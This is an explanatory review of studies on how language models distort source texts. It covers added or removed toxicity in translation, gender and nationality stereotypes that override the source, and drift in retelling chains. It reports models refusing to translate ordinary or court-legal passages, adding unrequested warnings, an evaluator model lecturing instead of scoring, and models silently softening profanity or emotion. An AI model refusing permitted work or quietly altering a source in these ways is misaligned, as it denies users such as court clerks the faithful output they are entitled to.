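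The classifier flagged few translations from any system. For translations into English, it flagged 1.10% of NLLB's output and 0.25% of the output of Gemma 3, a general-purpose LLM from Google. For translations out of English, it flagged less than 0.1% of the output of each of the four systems. Some of these flags must be false alarms, since the researchers set the threshold for the difference so that about 5% of harmless translations would exceed it.

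This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that LLMs have solved the problem that the 2022 study found. The test sentences were deliberately non-toxic, and *Omnilingual MT* acknowledges that they may rarely trigger added toxicity. The same version of NLLB had an average rate of 0.36% when it translated the template sentences out of English, but 0.07% in the newer test, so the difference must come from the sentences, the languages and the method of detection. The researchers evaluated the classifier in only 30 languages, and it may miss toxic words in many of the others. A fair comparison would have current LLMs translate the old template sentences.

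Hallucination rates provide a rough upper limit for one of the two routes. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (Tang, Chatterjee and Garg, 2025) tested ALMA-7B-R, an LLM built for translation, by having it translate half a million English news sentences into five languages. Its hallucination rates ranged from 0.01% for German to 0.46% for Chinese. Even if one in eight of the Chinese hallucinations were toxic, as in Tamil, only about one Chinese translation in 1,700 would contain a toxic hallucination. Further training on pairs of hallucinated and corrected translations reduced the hallucination rates by 96% on average.

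Most of these languages have plenty of training text, so the results don't show how LLMs behave in the languages where M2M-100 did worst. The results also don't cover wrong word choices like "marica".

### Refusing to translate

An LLM can also refuse to translate a text, which conventional translation programs rarely do. Post-training teaches LLMs to avoid offensive output, and a faithful translation of an offensive text is itself offensive. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes using an LLM to translate most of the training examples but a conventional service for the unsafe ones, because LLMs often refuse to translate them.

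Models sometimes refuse to translate even ordinary sentences. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 109 test translations (0.55%) and Google's PaLM 2 for 23 (0.12%). The researchers read all of these sentences and found that they touched on topics such as drugs, explosives, sexual content or killing. Refusals also depended on the output language. "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" was translated correctly into Polish but triggered the content filter in Czech.

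Rates are higher for material that is actually disturbing. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses LLMs on its own computers to draft translations between the country's official languages, and its criminal cases contain detailed descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 most severe passages they could find in the court's published rulings. They prepared each passage in German, French, Italian and English, then asked five models to translate each version into the other three, running every request three times.

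| Model | Refused to translate | Translated but added a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An added warning that a passage is deeply disturbing has no basis in the source, so it fits the definition of a hallucination, even though it is meant to protect the reader. In a court, it may also look like an attempt to influence how staff judge the case. Gemma 4 added a warning to more than a quarter of its translations, yet a study that counted only refusals would rank it among the most faithful of the five models.

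Output language also had a large effect here. Llama refused 13.6% of requests for a French translation and 1.9% of requests for a German one. Gemma added warnings to 41% of its English translations and to 20% to 23% of those into other languages. Wuhrmann and colleagues take this as a sign that developers apply safety training unevenly across languages. About a quarter of the variation was random, so a clerk who gets a refusal may get a translation by asking again.

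Qwen3 neither refused nor added a warning, so an LLM can evidently translate such passages without doing either. Further training on translation examples can also reduce refusals. It did so in all 17 languages tested in *Translate, then Detect* (2025), in which researchers at Meta had Llama 3.1 8B translate toxic and non-toxic posts. Annotators checked a sample of posts that the original model had apparently refused to translate and found that the retrained model had translated all of them. They also found that the program used to detect refusals was unreliable in some languages. For example, only 40% of the Arabic translations it flagged were real refusals.

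### Softening

A refusal is obvious to users, but those who don't know the source language can't tell when a translation has turned an obscenity into a mild complaint.

*When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares how human translators and LLMs handle social media posts, using four collections with human translations. The collections' translation guidelines differ on matters such as informal acronyms and hashtags, but all four call for keeping open profanity in the translation. Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, tended to choose softer words. For example, the human translator rendered "réveil casse couille", from a French post, as "a pain in the ass of a wake-up", while Gemma wrote "a rough awakening".

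When the researchers gave Gemma the collection's guidelines, including the one about profanity, it wrote "a shitty wake-up", which is much closer in tone. COMET, a widely used automatic measure of translation quality, scored the soft version 72.7 out of 100 and the rude one 73.0. The researchers treat a gap that small as meaningless, so a developer who relied on this score would probably miss the softening.

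Asking for profanity was meant to keep models from removing it, but it sometimes led Gemma to invent swearwords or explicit terms that weren't in the post. Llama 3.1 8B refused more often, probably because the guidelines mentioned profanity. It declined up to 3% of posts in a collection without the guidelines and up to 8% with them. Tower, an LLM trained specifically for translation, didn't show this tendency to refuse, but it largely ignored the guidelines.

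Nishimwe and colleagues identified Gemma's softening by reading its translations but don't give a rate for it, which is a serious gap because softening is the most direct counterpart to added toxicity. Other researchers consider softening likely enough to guard against. *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of hate speech detection in Urdu, uses a prompt for translating posts into English that instructs models to preserve tone and intensity and includes the words "do not soften or sanitise".

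Some indirect evidence suggests that much of the toxicity survives translation. *Translate, then Detect* mainly tested whether translating posts into English makes toxic ones easier to identify. In 13 of 16 languages, the best combination of a translation program and an English classifier beat the best available classifier that worked on the original text and hadn't been trained on similar posts. That would hardly be possible if translation routinely removed the offensive content. But a classifier can recognize a toxic post even after its worst word has become a milder insult, so translation could still be softening a good deal of the language.

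Most models in these studies are small or medium-sized ones that anyone can download. The strongest commercial models of 2026 may refuse and soften more or less often than these do.

### Counting in both directions

A program that refused every request, or replaced every insult with a compliment, would have no added toxicity. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* explicitly excludes deletions from its definition, and mentions a broader term, "deviation in toxicity", for changes of both kinds. Counting only additions may be enough for developers who want to avoid offending users, but like a search of captions for taboo words, it can't establish whether errors lean toward harm. The main tests of added toxicity can't detect removals anyway, because their source sentences contain no toxic words.

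The formula in *Omnilingual MT* could measure both added and removed toxicity, because a translation that is milder than its source gets a negative result. The average for NLLB's translations out of English was slightly negative. However, the researchers flagged only increases, and their source sentences were non-toxic, so there was almost nothing to soften. With offensive sources and a second threshold for large decreases, the same method would detect both kinds of error. Researchers should report the two rates separately, because an average of zero could mean that a program is faithful or that it exaggerates half of all insults and softens the rest.

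A two-way test would also need to measure degrees of offensiveness. A word list can show that a source and its translation both contain a toxic word, but it can't distinguish a faithful translation from one that turns "idiot" into a racial slur. Bilingual readers could rate each source and its translation on the same scale, without knowing whether a person or a program had translated it. The human translations would provide a baseline, since people soften insults too, and some insults have no equivalent of the same strength. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) uses a related design within a single language, comparing sentences that contain slurs with paraphrases by an LLM that wasn't told to tone them down.

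Using LLMs as the raters would be much cheaper but may not work. Wuhrmann and colleagues had three LLMs judge the Swiss translations. The three agreed almost perfectly on which responses were refusals but were so inconsistent about which translations had sanitized the source that the researchers dropped the measure. An LLM may also object to a text instead of rating it. In *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024), an LLM asked to score the translation of a profane post apologized and recommended "more neutral and respectful language".

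## Stereotypes that fill gaps or override the source

Suppose a program translates "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation" into Spanish and writes "el doctor" (a male doctor) and "la enfermera" (a female nurse). The doctor in the English sentence is a woman, so this is a stereotype-consistent error, meaning one that makes the output fit a social stereotype better than the source does. The translation is still polite and fluent, and a check for toxic words would not catch the error. A single mistake like this could be an accident, and most of the harm comes from the pattern across many translations.

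The English sentence doesn't specify the nurse's gender, but Spanish has separate words for a male and a female nurse, so the program has to pick one or rephrase. "La enfermera" may reflect a stereotype, but only "el doctor" is plainly unfaithful, because it contradicts the source.

### A hard case

It is sometimes unclear whether the source specifies a person's gender. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test in which ChatGPT translated "The cook prepared a soup for the housekeeper because he helped clean the room" into Italian. ChatGPT wrote "la governante", a female housekeeper, as it did when "she" replaced "he".

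In the doctor sentence, "her" can't mean the nurse, because the grammar would then require "herself". Grammar doesn't settle who "he" is in the housekeeper sentence. If the cook helped clean the room, the housekeeper's gender is unstated and "la governante" is an acceptable guess. But most readers would take "he" to be the housekeeper, since the soup makes more sense as thanks for the housekeeper's help. People agree roughly 95% of the time on whom the pronoun refers to in such sentences (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019, *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*).

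Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of whether the translation is excusable given the remaining doubt about who "he" is. Suppose nine in ten housekeepers are women, cooks are equally likely to be men or women, and there is a 5% chance that "he" means the cook.

P("he" | male housekeeper) = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

P("he" | female housekeeper) = 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

The pronoun favors a man by 39 to 1, and the occupation favors a woman by 9 to 1. Together they make the odds more than 4 to 1 that the housekeeper is a man, so "la governante" is the wrong choice even for a translator who takes the occupation into account.

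Vocabulary may explain part of the mistake. "Il governante" usually means a ruler, so a translator would need a different noun for a male housekeeper. Stanovsky and colleagues mention similar gaps, such as the Spanish "sastre" (tailor), which they list as having no feminine form.

### The WinoMT test

The housekeeper sentence comes from WinoMT, which Stanovsky and colleagues assembled from two existing collections. WinoMT contains 3,888 English sentences, each with a person identified by occupation and a pronoun referring to them. Apart from 240 neutral sentences, the set is split almost evenly between men and women. It is also balanced between stereotypical pairings, such as a female nurse, and reversed ones, such as a male receptionist. US labor statistics determine which pairings count as stereotypical.

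After a system translates the sentences, a program finds the word for the occupation in each translation and identifies its gender from the article or the ending. The program's results matched native speakers' judgments 87% of the time, compared with 90% agreement among the native speakers.

In 2019, Google Translate got the gender right in 63.6% of its French translations and 39.6% of its Italian ones. Scores can fall below 50% because a translation with no detectable gender counts as wrong. All four commercial systems in the study scored higher on stereotypical sentences than on ones that reversed the stereotype, in every language tested. For Google Translate, the gap ranged from 10.8 points in Ukrainian to 37.8 in Hebrew.

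Stanovsky and colleagues also put "pretty" before each woman's occupation and "handsome" before each man's, which raised Google Translate's accuracy in Spanish from 53.1% to 63.5%. The pronoun already showed the gender, so the system was evidently responding to a second stereotype when it should have used the pronoun.

WinoMT counts errors in both directions, unlike the studies of children's captions and added toxicity. Most of its stereotypical sentences have a counterpart that reverses the stereotype by changing only the pronoun, so the difficulty of the rest of the sentence can't explain why a system does worse on one than on the other.

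### Language models as translators

LLMs have the same weakness. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, ran WinoMT on English-to-Italian translations by several systems. Llama 2 is a general-purpose LLM, and TowerInstruct is a version of it with further training for translation. mBART, like NLLB, is a conventional translation model. The table gives the share of translations with the correct gender:

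| System | "He", mostly male job | "He", mostly female job | "She", mostly female job | "She", mostly male job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 90.2% | 70.2% | 39.5% | 9.9% |
| TowerInstruct | 86.5% | 58.4% | 65.4% | 40.9% |
| NLLB | 87.4% | 70.4% | 62.5% | 24.2% |
| mBART | 92.2% | 71.9% | 61.0% | 35.9% |

TowerInstruct got 24% of the stereotypical sentences wrong and 50% of the reversed ones, so errors were about twice as common when the source contradicted the stereotype.

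But stereotypes about occupations explain only part of these results, because the systems also tend to use masculine forms whatever the job. Averaged across the two kinds of job, accuracy was more than 55 points higher for "he" than for "she" in Llama 2, and 19 points higher in TowerInstruct. Averaged across the two pronouns, a stereotypical pairing raised accuracy by 25 points in Llama 2 and 26 in TowerInstruct. Training for translation therefore removed about two thirds of the masculine bias but did not weaken the effect of occupational stereotypes.

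The masculine preference also causes errors that go against occupational stereotypes. Llama 2 used the correct feminine form for only 39.5% of the women in mostly female jobs, and many of its mistakes there must have turned the woman into a man. A study that reports only the total number of gender errors does not separate these from errors that fit the stereotypes.

Newer translation models follow the pronoun much more reliably. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* uses a stricter score, which counts a pair of sentences as correct only if the model gets the gender right for both "he" and "she". TowerPlus, a 9-billion-parameter model, scored from 64% in Italian to 87% in Spanish. Gemma 2, the general-purpose model that TowerPlus is based on, scored between 10% and 24% across the four languages tested.

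Yet TowerPlus is, if anything, more likely to choose masculine forms when the source doesn't specify gender. When the researchers replaced the pronoun with "they", 89% to 93% of TowerPlus's gendered translations were masculine, compared with 84% to 87% for Gemma 2. A model can therefore get better at preserving the gender a source states without choosing masculine and feminine forms more evenly when the source states none.

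The researchers also looked for the parts of each model that carry information from the pronoun to the occupation. They ranked the attention heads, small components that let a model use one word when it produces another, by how strongly they responded to the pronoun. Then they switched off the highest-ranked heads, less than 3% of the total. In sentences that each model had previously translated correctly, TowerInstruct now preferred the masculine article for 74% to 79% of the women, and TowerPlus for 19% to 28%. Every model preferred the feminine article for under 10% of the men, and switching off random heads had almost no effect.

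These models seem to produce a masculine form unless a signal from the pronoun overrides it. That fits the Bayesian account, in which a strong prior competes with evidence from the source, although the researchers can't rule out that masculine pronouns act through other parts of the model.

All the LLMs in these two studies are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. ChatGPT's mistake with the housekeeper shows that a leading product could still make such errors in mid-2026, but one sentence isn't enough to estimate how often it makes them.

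### Invented nationalities

Summarizers can also override the source when a person's name suggests a nationality that the text contradicts. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* using the opening paragraphs of more than 9,000 Wikipedia biographies, each of which states the person's nationality. They replaced each name with one from another country, left the rest unchanged, and counted how often a summary gave the nationality that matched the new name instead of the one in the text.

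For example, the researchers changed the French sprinter Antoine Richard's name to Naoki Tsukahara in a biography that still described him as a former athlete from France who had won several French titles. A summary by BART, a language model taken from an earlier project and further trained on BBC news summaries, stated that Tsukahara was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother, none of which was in the source.

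The table shows how often this happened, by the region the new name came from. Three rows show versions of BART that differ in how much of the model changed during summary training. PEGASUS is another summarizer.

| Summarizer | The Americas | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, whole model trained | 2.8% | 13.1% | 27.1% | 3.7% |
| BART, small added modules trained | 2.1% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 1.4% |
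| BART, last layer trained | 0.7% | 3.0% | 11.6% | 1.0% |
| PEGASUS | 0.6% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 1.6% |

The rates differed widely between countries in the same region. When the whole model was trained, BART invented a matching nationality for about a third of the Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese names, but only 16% of the Chinese ones. It did so for about 10% of Nigerian names, 2% of Kenyan names and none of the Tanzanian names.

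The rest of the biography also mattered. BART called people with Japanese names Japanese in 41% of the American biographies, but called people with American names American in only 13% of the Japanese ones. It invented a French nationality for people with French names in 51% of the Japanese biographies, so the problem isn't confined to Asian names.

The errors followed a similar pattern for names from outside Wikipedia, with rates of 26% for Chinese names and 32% for Vietnamese ones, compared with 4% for German names and 2% for French ones. This suggests that memorized Wikipedia articles were not the main cause, even though the original names all belonged to people with Wikipedia pages.

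Ladhak and colleagues then tested what the models had learned before they were trained to summarize. They gave the models sentences such as "Naoki Tsukahara is a citizen of ___" and checked whether the top guess was the country the name came from. BART's top guess matched for 71% of the Asian names and 14% of those from the Americas. Across countries, this accuracy correlated with the rate of invented nationalities at about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS.

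The correlation suggests that the errors come from associations the models learned in their initial training, but it doesn't explain why some associations are stronger. Stereotyped descriptions of Asian people in the training text could be responsible. Ladhak and colleagues also offer explanations that don't involve stereotypes. Japanese is closely tied to one country, while Swahili is a national language of both Kenya and Tanzania, and some names are easier to recognize by their spelling. The scoring may add to the difference because it counts a summary only if it gives the nationality assigned to the new name. A summary that called someone with a Tanzanian name Kenyan wouldn't count.

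Summary training mainly affected how often the associations appeared in the output. PEGASUS copied about eight words or word pieces at a time, while BART copied about two, which gave BART more opportunities to add something that wasn't in the source. Training only BART's last layer cut the overall rate from 12.9% to 4.6%, but it also made the summaries less similar to the human-written ones. Asian names had the highest rate in every version.

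Initial training may matter less in other tasks. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues studied two text classification tasks and found that bias in the task-specific data explained unequal results better than bias from initial training did.

Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues (2025), in *AdvSumm*, tried to make summarizers less sensitive to names without giving them any information about nationality. Their method trains the model to produce the right summary even when its internal representation of the article is slightly altered in the direction that would most damage the summary. This reduced BART's overall rate of invented nationalities from 5.6% to 1.8%, and its rate for Asian names from 13.4% to 4.4%. The rate for Asian names was still about 2.4 times the overall rate, as it had been before.

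Flan-T5, which had already been trained on many kinds of instructions, started at only 0.8% and barely improved. Both models also lost some summary quality by the standard measure. The method doesn't prevent other harmful inventions either. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a summary of an article about a church shooting added "wounding three others", which the article didn't mention.

### People left out and people made up

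A summarizer could also be biased in whom it mentions. *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2023) tested this with 683 news articles. The researchers made 20 versions of each article, randomly changing first names, titles and pronouns so that half the people in it were men and half were women. Seven summarizers, including three sizes of Llama 2, were almost equally likely to mention men and women, with odds that differed by at most 4%. When the researchers told one model to focus on women, the difference rose to 71%, which shows that their method can detect a real preference.

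The researchers altered the articles because ordinary news would have given a misleading result. In two large news collections, 62% and 74% of gendered words such as "father" and "mother" were male. A program that picks three sentences at random from each article has no gender preference, but it looks biased toward men if its output is compared with an even split. The apparent bias almost disappears when the output is compared with the articles instead.

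The summarizers did add mostly men when they named people who weren't in the article. Men made up between 81% and 94% of the added people whose gender the researchers could identify. The most common names from Llama 2 included Mikhail Gorbachev, Richard Nixon and Erich Honecker, who were prominent around the time of the events in the articles. Some were the real names that Steen and Markert had replaced, so the model was reproducing names from news in its training data. The men's prominence at the time can explain why their names appeared, without a stereotype that leaders are male.

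The models fine-tuned for summarization also credited articles to journalists who had nothing to do with them. Those trained on CNN stories named CNN contributors such as David Frum, and those trained on BBC stories named BBC contributors. This resembles Whisper's tendency to transcribe silence as a video sign-off. The contributors were mostly men, so these errors also skewed toward men.

One pattern looks more like a stereotype. BART trained on BBC data described women as the "first woman" or "first female" to hold a position in 23 summaries, and a man as the "first man" in only one. The articles about women and men differed only in names, titles and pronouns. "First woman" is surely the more common phrase in news, so the model may just be reproducing it, but the phrase still adds a false claim that makes a woman's appointment look exceptional. But these summaries were a tiny fraction of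 the thousands about women, and the researchers found no similar pattern in the other six models.

Most of the models were also about equally likely to mention people with names typical of Black and white Americans. The exception was BART with BBC training, which favored the Black-associated names.

### Do stereotypes cause unfaithful answers?

The translation and summary experiments change one detail at a time, but each covers only one kind of stereotype. In *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested stereotypes about age, disability, gender, religion and social class. They wrote short scenes with four people and a multiple-choice question that the text answers. In one scene, two neighbors get distressing news, and one has to calm the other before she breaks a coffee table. The question is who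 reacted violently.

Each scene has three versions that differ only in the neighbors' traits. In the stereotypical version, the violent neighbor has post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and the calm one has an unremarkable trait. The reversed version swaps these traits. In the neutral version, both neighbors have the same kind of trait.

All seven LLMs in the study made the fewest mistakes on the stereotypical version and the most on the reversed one. Five got more than 12% of the reversed scenes wrong, while GPT-4o-mini stayed below 6% on every version. The difference in errors between stereotypical and reversed scenes was statistically significant in 32 of 35 combinations of model and stereotype. GPT-4o-mini showed a clear effect for disability but none for age or gender.

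The study reports how significant each effect is, but this doesn't give its size. The researchers count the scenes that a model gets wrong only in the reversed version (*b*) and those that it gets wrong only in the stereotypical version (*c*), then calculate:

X = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If *b* is 60 and *c* is 40, X is 4, just above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. If they are 600 and 400, X is 40, although the ratio of *b* to *c* is the same. A large X can therefore come from a strong effect or from a large number of errors, and it doesn't measure how many extra mistakes a stereotype causes.

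Stereotypes affected how often the models confused the two people with the relevant traits, but not how often they chose one of the other people. If the reversed scenes were just harder to understand, both kinds of mistake should have become more common. The models were also nearly as confident when they confused the two people as when they answered correctly.

Because the text determines the correct answers, the experiment is good evidence that a stereotype can make a model misreport what it has just read. However, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and answering a multiple-choice question is different from writing a summary.

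### When a stereotype is good statistics

When the source leaves a question open, relying on a stereotype can be a sensible way to fill the gap. About 92% of US hairdressers are women, so a program that has to choose a gender for an American hairdresser whose gender the source doesn't give will be right more often if it chooses the feminine.

The argument doesn't justify translating "housekeeper" as the feminine "la governante" when the source calls the housekeeper "he", or stating that an athlete from France was born in Tokyo. In both cases, the source contains much better evidence than the occupation or the name.

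When a person's gender is unclear, models often don't guess the one that is more common in the person's occupation. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports that four models labeled hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of ambiguous images, although most hairdressers are women. The prompt forced a guess by asking whether the person was male or female. When asked only to describe what the person was doing, most of the models avoided mentioning gender.

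Translations show a similar masculine default. When the English source didn't indicate a person's gender, both models in *ConGA* (2026), a study of gender in translation, mostly chose masculine forms. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) found the same preference in every system it tested translating from Basque. The choice of gender had only a limited connection to who does which job.

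Grammar may account for some of this. Many languages traditionally use the masculine for a person of unknown gender, so an Italian reader won't necessarily conclude that "il professore" is a man. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* attributes the preference partly to this convention and partly to how often masculine forms appear in the training text. But the convention can't explain why models describe a hairdresser in a picture as male.

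A program that makes the same guess every time distributes its errors unfairly, even if the guess is usually right. If 100 sentences describe hairdressers without stating their gender, and 92 of the hairdressers are women, a program that always chooses the feminine makes only eight errors, but all of them turn men into women. The error rate is 8% overall and 100% for male hairdressers, so a man whose work the program translates every day would be misgendered every time.

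Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* that a good model should be confident about gender when the source makes it clear and uncertain when it doesn't. They drew 128 translations of each sentence from several conventional models and examined how much the translations varied. Models that were accurate when gender was clear weren't necessarily uncertain when it was ambiguous, and a method for reducing bias affected the two kinds of sentence differently.

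They describe an unbiased model as one that gives masculine and feminine forms equal probability when the source leaves gender open. Someone who thinks a translator should use labor statistics would instead want feminine forms 92% of the time for American hairdressers. Both sides could accept a program that shows more than one translation, so that a user who knows the hairdresser's gender can choose the right one. Google Translate was doing this for some sentences by 2019.

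## Summaries and retellings: which threats and emotions survive

A summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose a report on a street festival contains 20 details, four about a fight and 16 about the music, the food and the weather. A summary that keeps three details about the fight and four of the others raises the share about fighting from 20% to 43%. A skew can come from which details the program keeps and how it resolves ambiguous ones, as well as from details it invents.

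One way to measure such a skew is to compare how often each kind of detail survives:

retention ratio = P(kept | threatening) / P(kept | not threatening)

In the festival example, the ratio is 3/4 divided by 4/16, which is 3. That isn't necessarily a fault, because most people summarizing the report would also mention the fight. The fairest baseline is what careful human summarizers keep, and few studies measure it.

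A summary can keep an event but change its tone. If a report describes "a savage beating" and the summary mentions "an altercation", a researcher who counts details will record the fight as kept, while one who scores emotional intensity will record it as softened.

### The telephone game

Much of the evidence comes from transmission chains, experiments in which each output becomes the next input, as in the telephone game. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett popularized the method in a 1932 book. He found that people change stories considerably as they pass them on, according to *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*. Chains make small preferences easy to see. If one detail has a 90% chance of surviving each retelling and another has an 80% chance, their survival rates differ by only 10 percentage points after one retelling. After ten, the first survives in 35%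 of chains and the second in 11%.

Bebbington and colleagues found in 2017 that negative events in a story survived retelling better than positive ones, and that people tended to retell ambiguous events as negative, according to *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023). A feeling can also survive retelling when the facts behind it are lost. In a large experiment reported in *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* (Breithaupt, Li and colleagues, 2018), retellings stayed about as surprising as the original story even when the surprising event had changed.

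Griffiths and Kalish showed mathematically in 2007 that when learners who follow Bayes' rule pass a message along a chain, their interpretations drift toward the learners' prior, whatever the first message was. In this model, each learner hears what the previous one said, picks an interpretation at random according to its probability, and passes it on.

Suppose a story begins with a man helping an old woman with her bag. Before hearing anything, listeners consider a theft twice as likely as a good deed, and each retelling has a 10% chance of giving the wrong impression. By Bayes' rule, a listener who gets the impression that the man helped will still conclude that he stole the bag 18% of the time. With both kinds of mistake included, about 26% of accounts of help turn into accounts of theft at each retelling, and about 13% of accounts of theft turn into accounts of help. If every chain starts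 with help, 61% describe a theft after five retellings and 66% after ten. The share levels off at two thirds, the listeners' prior probability of theft.

The text at the end of a long chain of LLM retellings may not reveal the model's prior. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, think it may be a mistake to assume that LLMs have priors in the way people do. They look instead for "attractors", values that texts move toward from many different starting points, which doesn't require a theory of why the texts move. A model told to shorten a story also isn't inferring what originally happened, so the end of the chain reflects the instruction as well as the model's expectations.

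### What ChatGPT kept in 2023

Acerbi and Stubbersfield recorded their hypotheses in advance, then gave ChatGPT material from five earlier experiments with people. They asked the January 2023 version to summarize each story, allowing it to "omit some information", then to summarize its own summary, and then to summarize the result once more. They ran five of these chains for each experiment and counted which details survived.

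| Comparison | Effect (β) |
|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes, compared with details that contradict them | 0.058 |
| Negative events, compared with positive ones | 0.117 |
| Ambiguous details resolved negatively, compared with other outcomes | 0.183 |
| Social information, compared with other information | 0.321 |
| Threat-related product information, compared with other product information | 0.523 |

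Each β is roughly a difference between two proportions, so ChatGPT kept about 12 percentage points more of the negative events than of the positive ones, and about 6 points more of the stereotypical details than of the others.

The summaries here come closest to adding a threat when they resolve ambiguous details. In one story, a girl flying to Australia sees a man "take an old woman's bag". A summary can keep that wording, say that he helped the woman, or say that he robbed her. Calling it a robbery adds a crime that the source left open. ChatGPT mostly resolved such details negatively, as did the people in the original experiment.

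The largest effect appeared when ChatGPT received a report on a product that a friend was thinking of buying, such as a running shoe called Lancer. It tended to keep threats, such as the statement that the shoe's strap could cause sprained ankles, and to drop statements that the fabric might smell or that the company analyzes how customers run. This effect is also the easiest to justify, because anyone advising a friend would probably do the same. When the researchers left out the threats and compared other negative statements with neutral ones, the effect fell to 0.070.

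These results are less general than the statistics suggest. Most of the experiments used a single story, and ChatGPT's summaries of a given story varied little. Five chains can show that ChatGPT reliably kept the bad events in that story, but not that it would do so in others. If the bad events were more important to the plot, a summarizer with no bias toward negative events would also keep them.

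The effects generally appeared at the first step, so even someone who asked for just one summary would be affected. In the human results on gender stereotypes, by contrast, details that contradicted the stereotypes survived better early in the chain and worse later.

### Toxic wording disappears

Perez and colleagues ran longer chains with six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. They started with 20 human-written texts and asked the models to rephrase the text, write a new one inspired by it, or continue it. Only the rephrasing task required the models to preserve the text's meaning. For each combination of model, task and text, they ran five chains of 50 steps.

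A classifier scored each text in the chains from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. The scores quickly fell to a narrow range around zero. But when the models rephrased, the mix of positive and negative texts stayed about the same as at the start.

To measure how strongly a chain pulls texts toward a particular value, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the final score from the initial one:

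final score = I + s × initial score

The strength of the pull is 1 − s, and the value that texts move toward is I / (1 − s). Suppose one text's toxicity falls from 0.9 to 0.10 and another's falls from 0.1 to 0.02. Then s is 0.1 and I is 0.01. The strength is 0.9 because the chain removed nine tenths of the difference between the two texts. Further chains would bring both to about 0.011. In the experiments, toxicity had a stronger pull than positivity, reading difficulty or length.

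The researchers also compared two models, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, with their base versions, which hadn't gone through post-training. The post-trained versions reduced toxicity more strongly, but toxicity ended at nearly the same level in both, so post-training evidently isn't the only reason toxic language disappears. Perez and colleagues suggest that developers may have filtered toxic text out of the training data. Another possible reason is that toxic wording is uncommon in ordinary prose, so repeated paraphrasing tends to replace it.

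As with word lists, a low toxicity score doesn't mean that a text contains no threats.

### A hundred retellings by Gemini

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, on much longer chains. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each condition. At each step, the model received a text and an instruction to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent".

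One experiment used five versions of a social media post in which someone leaves a job, accepts a new one and moves to another city. The versions ranged from a flat statement to one with capital letters, crying and several exclamation marks. An LLM rated their emotional intensity from 1 to 7:

| Emotion in the original post | Start | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Low | 3.16 | 1.83 |
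| Medium | 4.02 | 3.17 |
| High | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| Very high | 6.75 | 3.65 |

Every post lost emotional intensity, and the two most emotional posts lost over three points each. The second most emotional post ended up less emotional than the low-intensity one, and its tone went from happy to slightly negative. Each level had only one post, so this result may depend on that post's wording, which included both "thrilled" and "terrified". The 100 chains show how much Gemini's output varies when it starts from the same text, but not how much the results would vary between texts.

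In another experiment, the post kept the same basic facts but expressed anger, anxiety, disgust, joy or hope. An LLM picked whichever of the five emotions best described each retelling. The table shows how often it picked the original one:

| Original emotion | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After a final version for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
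| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

Anger and anxiety survived, so Gemini didn't remove negative emotions in general. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that basic emotions survive while more complex ones, such as the moral condemnation in the disgusted post, do not.

The loss of disgust may have a simpler explanation in how survival was measured. The LLM had to choose one of five emotions and couldn't call a post neutral. Without the expressions of revulsion, the post describes a person starting a new job in a new city, which sounds more like hope than any of the other four emotions. After 100 steps, the LLM classed 61% of the originally disgusted posts as hopeful and 33% as anxious. The forced choice could also exaggerate how well anger survived, since a post with only a trace of anger might still count as angry. But the angry posts remained clearly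 negative in tone, at 2.24 on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), compared with 1.28 at the start.

Anxiety changed most in the final step, when Ghafouri and Ferrara asked Gemini to share the text with a human reader. The share of anxious posts fell from 96% to 27%, mostly because Gemini made them hopeful. They think that mentioning a human triggered Gemini's training to be helpful, and that Gemini equated being helpful with being positive. This is plausible, but they didn't test a version of Gemini without post-training.

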